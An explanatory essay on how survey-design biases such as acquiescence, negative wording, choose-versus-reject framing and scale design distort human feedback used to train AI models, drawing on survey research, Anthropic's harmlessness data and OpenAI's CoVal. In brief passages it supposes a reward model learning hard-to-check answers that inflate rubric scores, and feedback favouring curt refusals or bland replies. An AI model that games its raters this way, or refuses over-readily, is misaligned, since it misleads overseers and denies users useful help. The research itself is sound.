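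Suppose a survey splits its sample in half. In one half, 60% agree that a model should refuse a request, and in the other, 55% agree that it should not. If everyone has to agree or disagree, the second result implies that 45% want a refusal. The corrected estimate of support for refusal is (60 + 45)/2 = 52.5%, and the bias from the tendency to agree is (60 − 45)/2 = 7.5 points. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of random error is about 2 points either way.

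The shares of people who agreed with each version, 60% and 55%, add up to 115%. Apart from random error, this is possible only if at least 15% of people would have agreed with whichever version they saw. The true share could be higher, because people who would reject both versions, like those who neither forbid nor allow, lower the total.

The correction assumes that both versions attract the same amount of extra agreement. Hill and Roberts did not test this, and they advise researchers to also report the two results separately. Suppose "should refuse" sounds responsible and draws 12 points of extra agreement, while "should not refuse" draws only 3. If 48% of people really want a refusal, the first version will show 60% and the second will imply 45%, as before. The correction would still give 52.5%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that a majority wants a refusal. Without the assumption,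 the results show only that the true figure lies between 45% and 60%, provided that neither version makes people less likely to agree.

Even when the assumption holds, the correction applies to a group and can't be used to identify which individual answers were wrong. A group-level correction is enough for a survey that reports a percentage, but it is less useful for a developer who trains a model on each answer separately.

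### Who agrees more

Survey researchers have long associated acquiescence with less education. In 1960, *The American Voter*, a study of US elections, showed that less educated people seemed more authoritarian because they agreed more often with the statements on the questionnaire. *Are acquiescent and extreme response styles related to low intelligence and education?* (2008) found more acquiescence among less educated and older people in the World Values Survey, which covers many countries.

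Recent evidence on education is less clear. Hill and Roberts first reported that less educated people acquiesced more, but their data supplier had recorded the education level of 14 respondents as −3105. In their published correction (Hill and Roberts, 2025), more educated people appeared to acquiesce more instead. Their main results did not change.

Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein found the error and repeated part of the experiment to explain the reversal (*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, 2026). They ran it on the original survey platform and on a second one with a better record of genuine, attentive respondents.

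| Survey | Average gap between versions | Link with education |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, corrected | 14.7 points | More educated people acquiesce more |
| Repeat on the same platform | 11.7 points | More educated people acquiesce more |
| Repeat on the better platform | 4.9 points | None |

These are full gaps, and the bias in Hill and Roberts's formula is half the gap, or about 7 points in the original data and 2.5 on the better platform. Cruz and colleagues conclude that inattentive and dishonest respondents, some of whom falsely claimed postgraduate degrees, had produced the link with education. On the original platform, the link was weaker but still present among people who had passed every attention check.

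For a developer who hires raters online, the choice of supplier may therefore matter more than the raters' schooling. This is an inference from surveys about politics, however, and rating companies may dismiss careless workers more often than survey platforms do.

Differences between countries could be a greater problem for a global pool of raters. *Clusters of cultures* (Van Vlimmeren, Moors and Gelissen, 2016) cites earlier work that found more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) describes a study of 26 countries in which acquiescence was higher where people accept large inequalities of power and where they put the group before the individual. In *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles*, which covers 55 cultural groups in 33 nations, acquiescence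 on agree/disagree scales was strongest among people who see themselves as similar to others.

Suppose exactly half the people in each of two countries want a chatbot to refuse a request, but acquiescence adds 3 percentage points to agreement in one country and 12 in the other. Then 53% in the first country and 62% in the second would agree with the statement "The chatbot should refuse." A developer might conclude that the second country is more cautious and adjust the chatbot there. If the statement were "The chatbot should not refuse," the same percentages would agree, so support for refusal would appear to be 47% and 38%, and the second country would look more permissive.

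Some studies find only a small effect. *What is Style and What is Bias in Cross-Cultural Comparisons?* combines earlier studies and reports preliminary evidence that acquiescence has a small but systematic influence on answers. In *Measurement error when surveying issue positions*, Backström, Cernat and colleagues (2025) asked a Finnish panel about the same ten political proposals twice, sometimes with a different answer scale. About 76% of the variation in answers reflected people's opinions and 23% was random error, so acquiescence could account for very little of it.

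The Finnish result is compatible with acquiescence causing a sizeable bias in percentages, because an analysis of variation detects acquiescence only if some people do it more than others. If everyone's answers shifted by the same amount, the average would move but the variation would stay the same. Backström and colleagues also measured acquiescence by reversing a scale that ran from "bad proposal" to "good proposal", so their respondents had no statement to agree with.

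### Questions that name degrees

A developer can ask people how harmful a reply is, with answers from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", instead of asking whether they agree that it is harmful. This question is item-specific, meaning that its answer options are degrees of the quality being rated, and it gives people no statement to agree with.

Raters also need fewer mental steps to answer a direct question, such as "How helpful is this reply?", than to agree or disagree with a statement. A rater who thinks a reply is fairly helpful and sees the statement "This reply is very helpful" has to decide whether "fairly" is close enough to "very" to count as agreement, then how strongly to agree. Disagreement can also be ambiguous. A rater who rejects "This reply is fairly cautious" may think the reply is reckless or extremely cautious.

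Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples of people in many countries. Respondents answered questions on the same topics twice, about an hour apart and in different formats. The researchers could then estimate how much of the variation in answers came from three sources: the opinion itself, the format, and random error. Their measure of quality is

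Quality = reliability × validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that is not random. Validity is the share of that non-random variation that comes from people's opinions rather than how they use the response format. Acquiescence lowers validity because it is a consistent habit unrelated to a person's opinion.

One question was whether doctors discuss a treatment with their patients before deciding on it. The answers in the item-specific version ranged from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". The table gives averages over 14 countries.

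| Version | Reliability | Validity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-specific | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Agree/disagree: doctors "usually" discuss it | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Agree/disagree: doctors "rarely" discuss it | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Item-specific questions also did better on average in an experiment about people's jobs and another about immigration. One exception was a question about whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients, where quality was poor in every format and the "usually" statement did best. Saris and colleagues think respondents didn't know the answer.

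*Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) used the 2012 American National Election Study to compare agree/disagree and item-specific questions about political efficacy, people's sense that they can influence politics. The item-specific questions were no more reliable or valid, even among the respondents most likely to acquiesce. Lelkes and Weiss suggest that either agree/disagree questions do little harm or item-specific questions don't prevent acquiescence.

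Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure quality. A person who agrees with everything is very consistent, so acquiescence can make agree/disagree answers look reliable. It can also strengthen their correlation with other agree/disagree answers, which researchers may take as evidence of validity. Saris and colleagues' method separates this habit from the respondent's opinion, but simpler comparisons may not. *Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers* (Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of Facebook use in which removing the effect of the format lowered the apparent reliability and validity of the agree/disagree questions but not of the item-specific ones.

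The benefit of an item-specific question also depends on which statement it replaces. In the table above, changing "rarely" to "usually" nearly doubled the quality of the agree/disagree version. Layout may matter too. Dykema and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which people paid more attention to item-specific options when these changed from one question to the next. When every question in a grid had the same options, the two formats took equally long to answer. In Dykema and colleagues' own experiment with 64 people, the agree/disagree scale was more reliable and neither format was more valid, but people seemed to think harder about the item-specific questions.

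Item-specific questions may also help for reasons unrelated to acquiescence. In the experiment about jobs, the original format asked how true a statement was. Its validity was almost perfect, and its lower quality came from random error. People had no consistent habit for a new format to remove, but they may have found the direct questions easier to answer. That would also explain Lelkes and Weiss's result, since clearer questions needn't help acquiescent people more than others.

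### Where agreement can enter AI feedback

The tendency to agree is likely to affect safety labels, since raters often answer a yes-or-no question such as "Is this reply harmful?" If some raters say yes out of habit, the developer will count too many replies as harmful, or too few if the question is "Is this reply safe?"

The error from automatic agreement is largest, relative to the true rate, when the thing being judged is rare. Suppose 2% of replies are harmful and 5% of answers are an automatic yes, with every other answer correct. Raters will call about 7% of replies harmful, and roughly seven in ten of those "harmful" labels will be wrong. Using the majority answer from three raters would remove most of these errors if they occurred at random, but not if raters tended to make them on the same confusing replies.

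There is little direct evidence that this tendency distorts the feedback. Balagopalan and colleagues changed the question to ask whether items complied with their codes. If people had a strong habit of saying yes, they should have reported fewer violations, but the change made no significant difference. This is evidence against a large effect in that task, though a small one is still possible.

The same problem arises when a person checks a response against the criteria in a rubric. If raters automatically said yes to a tenth of all criteria, whatever the response, scores would rise and the differences between them would shrink by a tenth, but the order of the responses would stay the same. The order can change if the rate of automatic yeses varies between responses. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a long technical answer meets 50% of its criteria, but raters can't follow it and 40%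 of their answers are an automatic yes. It will score 70%. A plain answer that meets 65% of its criteria and draws only 5% automatic yeses will score about 67%. A model trained on these scores would learn to write answers that are hard to check. None of the experiments described here measured this effect in rubric scoring.

Researchers have measured something closer to acquiescence in tasks where a person approves or corrects an AI system's answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure "according to the AI" and the question "Is this correct?" The researchers had actually chosen the figures, and had deliberately made some of them wrong.

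Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The second group made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but also wrongly marked fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). Adding work to one answer made people more likely to give the other, whether or not the figure was correct, as the low-effort explanation predicts. Beck and colleagues assigned the extra work at random, so we know it caused the difference.

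A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey of their attitudes to AI. Those with favourable attitudes missed more errors than sceptics did. They may have trusted the figures more. Acquiescence could also contribute to this link if the survey's six items mostly praised AI, since a person who agrees with such statements out of habit may also accept an AI's figures out of habit. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Nor did it matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong.

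Some of the mistakes had little to do with agreeing. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that took an understanding of the rules to spot. In one table, the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction. Only 21% of participants accepted it, although a general tendency to agree would have made them more likely to do so.

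Every participant saw a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how much the suggestions changed people's answers. A control group that labels the same items without suggestions would show this. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment on subjective labels suggested by language models, includes such a group. Even with a control group, trust in the suggested figure would look the same as a habit of answering yes. Asking some people "Is this incorrect?" would help to separate the two, because someone who trusts the figure would answer no.

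### Why a choice between two responses blocks this route

Acquiescence in the strict sense can't affect a rater's choice between response A and response B, because neither option means "agree". This is true however common acquiescence is among raters. A polite or deferential rater has no statement to endorse, and a tired one can't finish the task by saying yes. Such a rater may instead choose at random, which pulls the result towards 50%, or always choose the response that comes first, which is an order effect.

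Asking raters which of two responses is better protects against the tendency to agree, but that protection is easily lost. The tendency returns if the same comparison is worded as "Is response A better than response B?" or "The AI judge preferred response A. Do you agree?" Comparisons also can't replace every safety label, because the better of two responses may still be dangerous.

Survey researchers can do the same by showing people a claim and its opposite and asking which is more likely to be true. Cruz and colleagues recommend this in most cases. Hill and Roberts tried a related multiple-choice format and found no evidence that it worked better than the questions it replaced. They couldn't be sure, however, because they had no independent measure of what people believed.

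## Positive and negative wording

Item polarity is the direction, positive or negative, of a question or statement. Choosing between two responses gives people no statement to agree with, but the question still has a polarity because developers can ask which response is better or which is worse. They can also ask whether a single reply is safe or whether it is harmful, and they can word a rule as what a model should do or what it should avoid. If polarity didn't affect people's answers, developers could collect answers in one direction and reverse them afterwards, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done.

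### Why a negation is not a mirror image

The simplest problem is that people overlook the word "not". A rater hurrying through a list may read "This reply is not harmful" as "This reply is harmful" and record the opposite of their opinion.

A negated word can also be weaker than its apparent opposite. Suppose a user asks whether they can take two medicines together, and the chatbot says only that everyone reacts differently. A rater could call this reply "not harmful" because it recommends nothing dangerous, but hesitate to call it "safe" because the user may still take both.

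Negated statements take more work to judge, even for a rater who reads every word. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* (Nieto, Garrido and colleagues, 2021) describes a theory in which people compare each statement with what they believe. The comparison is harder when the two don't match, and harder still when the statement contains a negation. Under this theory, a rater who thinks a reply is harmful should find "This reply is harmful" easiest to judge, "This reply is safe" harder, and "This reply is not harmful" harder still.

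| Statement | Answer that fits the rater's belief | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "This reply is harmful." | Agree | Easiest |
| "This reply is safe." | Disagree | Harder |
| "This reply is not harmful." | Disagree | Harder still |
| "This reply is not safe." | Agree | Hardest |

A rater who rejects "not harmful" has to work out what the negation claims and then deny it, while a rater who accepts "not safe" first has to recognise that it means "harmful". Nieto and colleagues cite experiments in which inconsistent answers were more common for the second kind of judgement than for the first.

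The order of difficulty depends on what the rater believes. For a rater who thinks the reply is safe, "This reply is not harmful" is the hardest of the four statements. If the theory holds for AI feedback, a developer who uses that statement will get the most mistakes on safe replies and will count too few replies as safe.

### Cows in the rain

Questionnaire designers often reverse the wording of some items so that people can't get a high score just by agreeing with everything. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* (van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne, 2013) argues that this does more harm than good, because people easily miss that an item is reversed.

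The researchers analysed answers from 700 Dutch patients with inflammatory bowel disease to a 20-item questionnaire about fatigue. Ten items described fatigue, such as "I feel tired", and ten described fitness, such as "I feel fit". If reversing items worked well, scores on two items with the same content but opposite directions should have agreed closely once the researchers reversed one of them, and more closely than scores on two items with the same direction but slightly different content.

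Pairs of items with the same content did not correlate more strongly than pairs worded in the same direction. The average correlation over the ten pairs of each kind was 0.63 for same content and 0.65 for same direction. About 5% of patients gave strongly conflicting answers to a typical pair of either kind. Van Sonderen and colleagues conclude that inattention and confusion had contaminated the scores. The figures more clearly support a weaker conclusion, that reversing items brought no benefit. Every patient answered the same mixed questionnaire, so the study can't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes on one with all the items worded in the same direction.

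One pair of items suggests that automatic agreement was not the main problem. Of the 31 patients who gave strongly conflicting answers to "Physically I feel only able to do a little" and "Physically I can take on a lot", nine agreed with both statements and 22 disagreed with both. Some of the 22 may have misread an item, but a patient of moderate strength could honestly disagree with both, like the people who would neither forbid a speech nor allow it.

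Reversed items don't produce an accurate score for people who agree automatically. Someone who agrees with everything on a balanced questionnaire gets a middling score, whether they are exhausted or fit. This makes the score more accurate for the fit person, who would otherwise look exhausted, but less accurate for the exhausted person. Similarly, if a developer reversed half the criteria in a rubric, a rater who always said yes would give every response a middling score, however good or bad it was.

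### A better fit without better scores

Researchers have tried to remove wording effects statistically. Nieto and colleagues tested a popular method that treats each answer as a sum:

y_ij = μ_i + ζ_j + λ_i f_j + e_ij

Here y_ij is person j's answer to item i, μ_i is the item's usual level, and f_j is the opinion or trait the questionnaire is meant to measure. The number λ_i (lambda) is positive for positive items and negative for reversed ones. The term ζ_j (zeta) is the person's habit of giving high or low answers to everything, and e_ij is random error. The method estimates how much people differ in this habit and is designed to separate it from the opinion or trait.

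The researchers simulated data in which they knew everyone's true score, and made 40% of the simulated people answer some items inconsistently through carelessness, difficulty with mismatched statements, or acquiescence. Adding the habit to the model made it fit the data almost perfectly, but did not bring the estimated scores closer to the true ones. With carelessness, estimated and true scores correlated at 0.93 on average for the simpler model and 0.90 for the one with the habit. With acquiescence, the average was 0.95 for both. Among careless people who had answered half of their items the wrong way round, the correlation was 0.19 for the simpler model and 0.01 for the one with the habit.

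A model can fit the answers this well and still misdescribe the people who gave them. Suppose a questionnaire measures how cautious people want a chatbot to be, with λ = 1 for the positive half of the items and λ = −1 for the reversed half. Someone with a strong preference for caution, f = 2, should answer 2 points above the usual level on the positive items and 2 points below it on the reversed ones. If they miss every "not", they will answer 2 points above it on all of them. The model can reproduce those answers exactly with f = 0 and ζ = 2, which would misrepresent a strong preference for caution as no preference and a habit of giving high answers.

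The information needed to correct the score may be missing. In an illustration by Nieto and colleagues, two people answer ten items on a scale from 1 to 4, and their true totals are 14 and 36. If both misread all the negative items, both score 25. No formula that uses only the total can distinguish them, and even the full set of answers doesn't show whether a person misread the positive items or the negative ones.

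Real data from 329 Chilean students showed a similar pattern. Allowing for the habit made the model of a questionnaire about effort fit much better, but the share of variation in students' grades that the questionnaire explained fell from 14.7% to 14.0%. A better fit therefore does not prove that a developer's model of rater habits has recovered what each rater meant. Hill and Roberts's correction for acquiescence avoids this problem because it estimates only a group's percentage.

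### Choosing one option and rejecting the other

Wording a question positively or negatively can affect the answers even when nobody misreads it, as Eldar Shafir's *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993) showed. In one problem, participants imagined serving on a jury deciding which parent should have sole custody of a child. Parent A was unremarkable, with an average income and a reasonable rapport with the child. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems.

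Some participants said which parent they would award custody to, and others said which parent they would deny it to. Since one parent had to have custody, each parent's two percentages should have added up to 100% if the wording made no difference. But 64% awarded custody to Parent B and 55% denied it to Parent B, a total of 119%. Across Shafir's eight problems, the totals for the option with more good and more bad features ranged from 110% to 125%.

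Shafir's explanation, called compatibility, is that people give more weight to good features when choosing and to bad features when rejecting, because they look for reasons to do what they were asked to do. An option with many good and many bad features is therefore both chosen and rejected disproportionately often.

Later studies had trouble reproducing the result. Many Labs 2, a large replication project, gave the custody problem to thousands of people in several countries. FORRT's replication entry, *Choosing versus rejecting*, lists the effect as small and opposite to Shafir's. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, then gave all eight problems to 1,026 people online. Two problems produced effects like Shafir's, two produced opposite effects, and four produced none. The average effect was almost exactly zero.

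For each of the seven problems with two options, the table shows how many people preferred the option with more good and more bad features. The last column is calculated on the assumption that, when people were asked to reject an option, a quarter of them named the one they wanted to keep.

| Problem | Preferred it when choosing | Preferred it, judging by rejections | Calculated with a quarter answering backwards |
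|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 54.3% | 52.5% | 52% |
| Holiday | 44.4% | 48.6% | 47% |
| Course | 54.5% | 59.4% | 52% |
| First lottery | 81.7% | 68.8% | 66% |
| Second lottery | 85.2% | 66.6% | 68% |
| Ice cream | 56.4% | 53.1% | 53% |
| Election candidate | 9.3% | 29.1% | 30% |

In six of the seven problems, the calculation comes within 3 points of the result. If p is the share who prefer an option when choosing, and e is the share of rejecters who answer backwards, then

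Share preferring it, judging by rejections = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Such errors pull every result towards 50%. They make a popular option look less popular and an unpopular one look more popular.

The close match doesn't prove that a quarter of people made this mistake, because another theory predicts much the same pattern. According to the accentuation hypothesis, people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they weigh every difference between the options more heavily when choosing, which gives the favourite a larger lead among people asked to choose. Chandrashekar and colleagues found that their results fitted this hypothesis, and *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (2024) argues for it after comparing their results with Shafir's.

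Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that the meaning of the original descriptions had changed. People they asked to rate each feature saw average working hours and a reasonable rapport with the child as quite positive rather than neutral. They rewrote the custody problem with features that people now saw as clearly good, clearly bad or neutral. Among 552 participants, 71% of those awarding custody chose the parent with more good and bad features, and 57% of those denying custody rejected the same parent, a total of 128%. In a second new version, with 564 participants, the total was 119%.

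Neither backward answers nor accentuation easily explains the 71% and 57%. Both can shrink a favourite's lead, but the favourite should still win unless most people asked which option to reject answer backwards. In this experiment the winner changed, as compatibility predicts. But Shafir and Cheek selected the features to produce this effect, so their experiments show that it can still happen but don't measure how often.

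### "Which is better?" and "Which is worse?"

Asking which chatbot response is better or which is worse has the same structure as asking which parent should be awarded or denied custody. Suppose a user asks how to challenge a rent increase. Response A offers a detailed letter to the landlord but gets a legal deadline wrong. Response B offers correct but general advice. A developer randomly splits 2,000 raters into two equal groups, then asks the first group which response is better and the second which is worse. In the first group, 62% pick A as better, and in the second, 45% pick A as worse.

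If the change in wording had only reversed the question, the two shares for A would add up to 100%, apart from random error, but they add up to 107%. The second group's answers imply that 55% think A is better, which is 7 points lower than in the first group. That gap is about three times the typical size of a chance difference between groups this large. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's reward is 0.49 higher than B's based on the first group's answers and 0.20 higher based on the second group's.

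The gap has at least two possible explanations. Raters looking for the worse response may have paid more attention to the wrong deadline, as compatibility predicts, or about 29% of the second group may have clicked the better response by mistake. A single pair of responses can't show which is right, but a larger set could. If the cause is mistakes or accentuation, the gap should disappear for evenly matched pairs and change direction when A is the less popular response. If the cause is compatibility, the response with more good and bad features should get a total above 100% in all these cases.

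The cause also matters for a reward model. Accentuation only makes raters more or less decisive, but compatibility makes raters who are asked "Which is worse?" give more weight to weaknesses and less to strengths. A model trained on answers to that question might therefore learn to write bland responses with few faults. This is an inference from experiments about parents, lotteries and ice cream, not chatbot responses.

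### How Anthropic collected harmlessness comparisons

Anthropic's early work used both questions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters working on helpfulness picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. Raters working on harmlessness tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response at each turn.

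The company then reversed the harmlessness answers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict which response raters had found less harmful, as they explain in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. About 50 of the 324 people who contributed to their wider collection produced roughly 80% of its 38,961 attacks, so a few people's idea of harm strongly influenced the collection.

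In the Bradley-Terry formula, the reversal is exact:

P(A is worse) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_A − r_B)) = 1 − P(A is better)

This holds only if r_A and r_B are the same whichever question raters answer. It therefore assumes that raters weigh the features of a response the same way when looking for harm as when looking for harmlessness.

Reversing the labels also marks the less harmful response as preferred, even if it isn't very good. Suppose a user asks for help with a robbery. One response says "I can't answer that." The other also refuses, but explains the danger and asks whether the user is in debt. A rater looking for the more harmful response might see little difference, or might pick the second because it says more about the robbery, in which case the reversed label would mark the curt refusal as preferred. A rater asked for the best response would probably have picked the second.

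The question also determined what the raters saw next, because the conversation continued from the response they picked. Choosing the more harmful response each time made the conversations worse and worse. Anthropic's researchers concluded that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request looks like, because the data only showed what to avoid. They planned to ask for the best response in future and recommended that others do the same.

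In early versions of the task, raters had to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the least harmful response. Some found this confusing, and it often led to errors in the data. Asking for the most harmful response suited their goal better, so positive wording isn't always easier.

For *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, researchers told raters comparing models to prefer thoughtfully harmless responses to evasive ones. They suspect that this lowered the scores of an earlier model trained to be helpful and harmless, and raised those of one trained only to be helpful. The instruction changed what counted as a good response, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of positive or negative wording.

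### CoVal: a sign on top of a negation

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants in OpenAI's 2025 ranking survey also rated criteria for a good response. For each prompt, they saw six criteria and could add their own. They rated each one on a single scale from −10 to +10, where a positive number meant "do this", a negative number meant "avoid this", and the size of the number showed how much they cared.

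Some criteria already told the model to avoid something, so participants had to combine the negative wording with the sign of the rating. One published prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage to several wives) in rural Senegal. One of its criteria, "Do not mention Senegal, or mention another country", has a minus sign, and the combination can be read in at least three ways.

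| How someone might read the criterion | What the minus sign would then mean |
|---|---|
| It describes a bad response, which leaves out Senegal or brings in another country | The response should discuss Senegal and no other country |
| "Do not" covers both halves, so it describes a response that names no country | The response should name Senegal or another country |
| It is an order to leave out Senegal, and the minus sign repeats "avoid this" | The response should not mention Senegal |

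The first reading is almost certainly right, because the user asked about Senegal. But the reader needs the prompt to work this out, because the text and sign are ambiguous on their own. A criterion such as "Do not give a personal opinion" would be much harder to interpret with a minus sign, because some people want opinions from a chatbot and others don't.

Confusion about the sign could also hide agreement. Suppose 16 people all want a response to avoid lecturing the user, and they rate "Do not lecture". Ten give it +8, but six give it −8 because they think of lecturing as something to avoid. The average is +2, which looks like weak support for something everyone strongly wants. However, the published examples suggest that most people used the signs as intended. On a question about universal basic income, for example, presenting arguments for and against it got a plus sign, while taking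 a one-sided stance got a minus sign.

Hitzig and colleagues released the criteria in two versions. CoVal-full keeps about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, with their ratings. CoVal-core keeps up to four per prompt. A language model produced CoVal-core by rewriting all the criteria to have positive weights, merging those that overlapped, and selecting highly rated ones that didn't conflict. People also reviewed the results.

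Changing the sign of a criterion's weight does no damage if the new text is the exact opposite of the old one. Let s be 1 if a response meets the original criterion and 0 if it doesn't. With weight −w, the original criterion adds −ws to the response's score. The opposite criterion, with weight +w, adds w(1 − s) = w − ws. Every response gets the same extra w, so the difference between any two responses doesn't change. For instance, the full version has a criterion with a minus sign for hinting that poorer people are lazy, and the core version has one for not implying this.

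Other rewrites change what the criterion requires. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to legally avoid hiring them. The full version has the criterion "Avoid endorsing or repeating sexist stereotypes", with a plus sign. In the core version, this apparently became "Challenge sexist stereotypes". A response that refuses and warns about the law without mentioning the stereotype meets the first criterion but fails the second. The core version has four equally weighted criteria, so the response loses a quarter of the possible score.

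The original criterion already had a plus sign, so the rewriting step did not have to reverse it. The stronger wording may come from merging it with another criterion, which was about giving examples of successful women to dispel "antiquated ideas". Whatever the cause, someone who only wanted the chatbot to avoid repeating the stereotype now appears to want it to argue with the user.

Several core criteria begin with "Do not", even though their weights are positive. A response can meet these criteria by saying very little. In a published comparison of two GPT-5 models, a user wanted to adopt a child using forged documents. Both models met the two negative criteria (not giving instructions and not normalising bribery). They differed only on the positive ones (explaining the legal risks and recommending a legal expert).

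### What the CoVal validation tested

Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the criteria could predict people's preferences for new responses. The test covered 140 of the prompts and had 982 participants, 685 of whom had taken part before. Each participant ranked three responses to a prompt: the favourite from the original study, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be more helpful and clear.

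When two responses had different CoVal scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the same order with the full version and 76% with the core version. The criteria therefore contain information about what people want, including people who did not help write them.

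This validation doesn't test polarity, because participants ranked responses without seeing the criteria, so nobody rated the same criterion in opposite wordings. A score that adds up many criteria can also predict rankings fairly well even if a few have the wrong sign.

The full and core versions put about 90% of pairs in the same order, so rewriting the criteria usually made little difference to the ranking. But the core version also dropped and merged criteria and changed their weights, so the comparison doesn't show what rewording alone did. Both versions use the same ratings, so a participant's mistake about a sign could affect both.

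A split ballot would test the effect of polarity. Half the participants could rate "The response gives a personal opinion", and the other half could rate "The response gives no personal opinion". If polarity made no difference, the average ratings would be equal in size with opposite signs, such as −5 and +5. Averages of −6 and +3 would mean that people object to opinions more strongly than they ask for neutrality, and the weight of the rule would depend on which version the developer used.

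## Response scales, offered options and their order

Developers also choose which answers raters can give, and this limits what raters can report. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get rid of a wasps' nest in a shed, and the chatbot explains how to spray it at dusk. A developer could ask raters to score this reply from 1 to 7, call it good or bad, or compare it with a reply that recommends a pest controller. A rater who thinks the chatbot should first have asked whether anyone is allergic can say so only if the developer has offered that option.

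### How many points, and what to call them

On a scale with few points, raters have to give the same score to some replies they judge differently. If a rater would place two replies at 62 and 72 out of 100, a scale with five equal steps puts both on the fourth step, while a scale with ten steps separates them. With too many points, people can't tell neighbouring ones apart and choose between them partly at random. In the PRISM data, collected on a 100-point scale, raters sometimes scored identical replies dozens of points apart.

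Krosnick and Presser (2009) reviewed the survey evidence in *Question and Questionnaire Design* and suggested that seven-point scales are probably best. Other researchers disagree, as a table of studies in *Response Options* shows. A 1971 study found no difference among scales of 2 to 18 points. A 2011 review recommended seven points for scales with two opposite ends, such as "very bad" to "very good", but five for scales that measure how much of something there is. Most recommendations fall between five and nine points, and the choice within that range probably matters little.

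Raters may not use all the points on a scale. For *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on training models to ask good research questions, people scored questions from 1 to 5 on qualities such as effort and use of evidence. In the pilot, over 85% of the scores were 1 or 5, so the five-point scale worked almost like a yes-or-no question.

People also differ in how they use the same scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of judgments of aesthetic quality, one person's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of scores at the extremes, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% to 81% across raters. A score of 4 may therefore be higher praise from one person than from another. A developer can partly correct for this by comparing each score with that rater's average, as long as the raters judged similar items.

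Krosnick and Presser favour labelling every point in words, which tends to make answers more reliable. People understand "slightly better" in roughly the same way, but may interpret an unlabelled 5 very differently. Respondents also read meaning into the numbers themselves. In 1991, the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how successful they had been in life. On a scale from 0 to 10, 34% placed themselves in the lower half, from 0 to 5. On a scale from −5 to +5 with the same verbal labels at the ends, only 13% chose the matching points, from −5 to 0. Respondents apparently took the 0 on the first scale to mean a lack of success, and the negative numbers on the second to mean failure. CoVal's scale from −10 to +10 could have a similar effect, though nobody seems to have tested it.

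### The middle of the scale and "don't know"

A rater who picks the middle of a scale may be neutral, torn between good and bad points, or unable to judge. In a comparison, the midpoint is a tie. Krosnick and Presser think a midpoint is worth offering despite its ambiguity because, without one, people who would have chosen it seem to pick a neighbouring point at random. Anthropic's early scale for comparisons had eight grades and therefore no midpoint, so raters who saw no difference had to report a slight preference.

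Raters differ greatly in how readily they declare a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of ties ranged from none to 25.7% across raters, and raters who declared more ties agreed less with the group's ranking. The paper suggests that too many ties obscure real differences in quality. But part of the link may be automatic, because a tie can't match a group ranking that puts one item ahead.

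Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Krosnick and Presser generally advise against it, because people who have an opinion can use it to avoid working out an answer. Others think that leaving it out produces non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no real opinion. The evidence from labelling is more favourable to the option. Eckman and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment that offered "don't know" to half the raters. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change. In another study they describe, raters could mark their labels as uncertain. They did so more often for some types of text, and the model trained on the labels also performed poorly on those types.

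Offering "don't know" therefore seems to do little harm and can show where a task is difficult. Some of the 97% of raters who didn't choose it may still have had no opinion. Paid raters may worry that "don't know" will look like poor work, or may not notice that they are guessing.

### When scores and choices disagree

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used pairs of bets to demonstrate preference reversals, in which people choose one option but score the other higher. One bet might offer a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other might offer a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

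The usual explanation is that people asked for a price start from the amount they could win, because both are amounts of money, and don't adjust it enough for the risk. People asked to choose focus more on the chance of winning. In the weighted-sum model of a rater's choice, the response format changes the weights.

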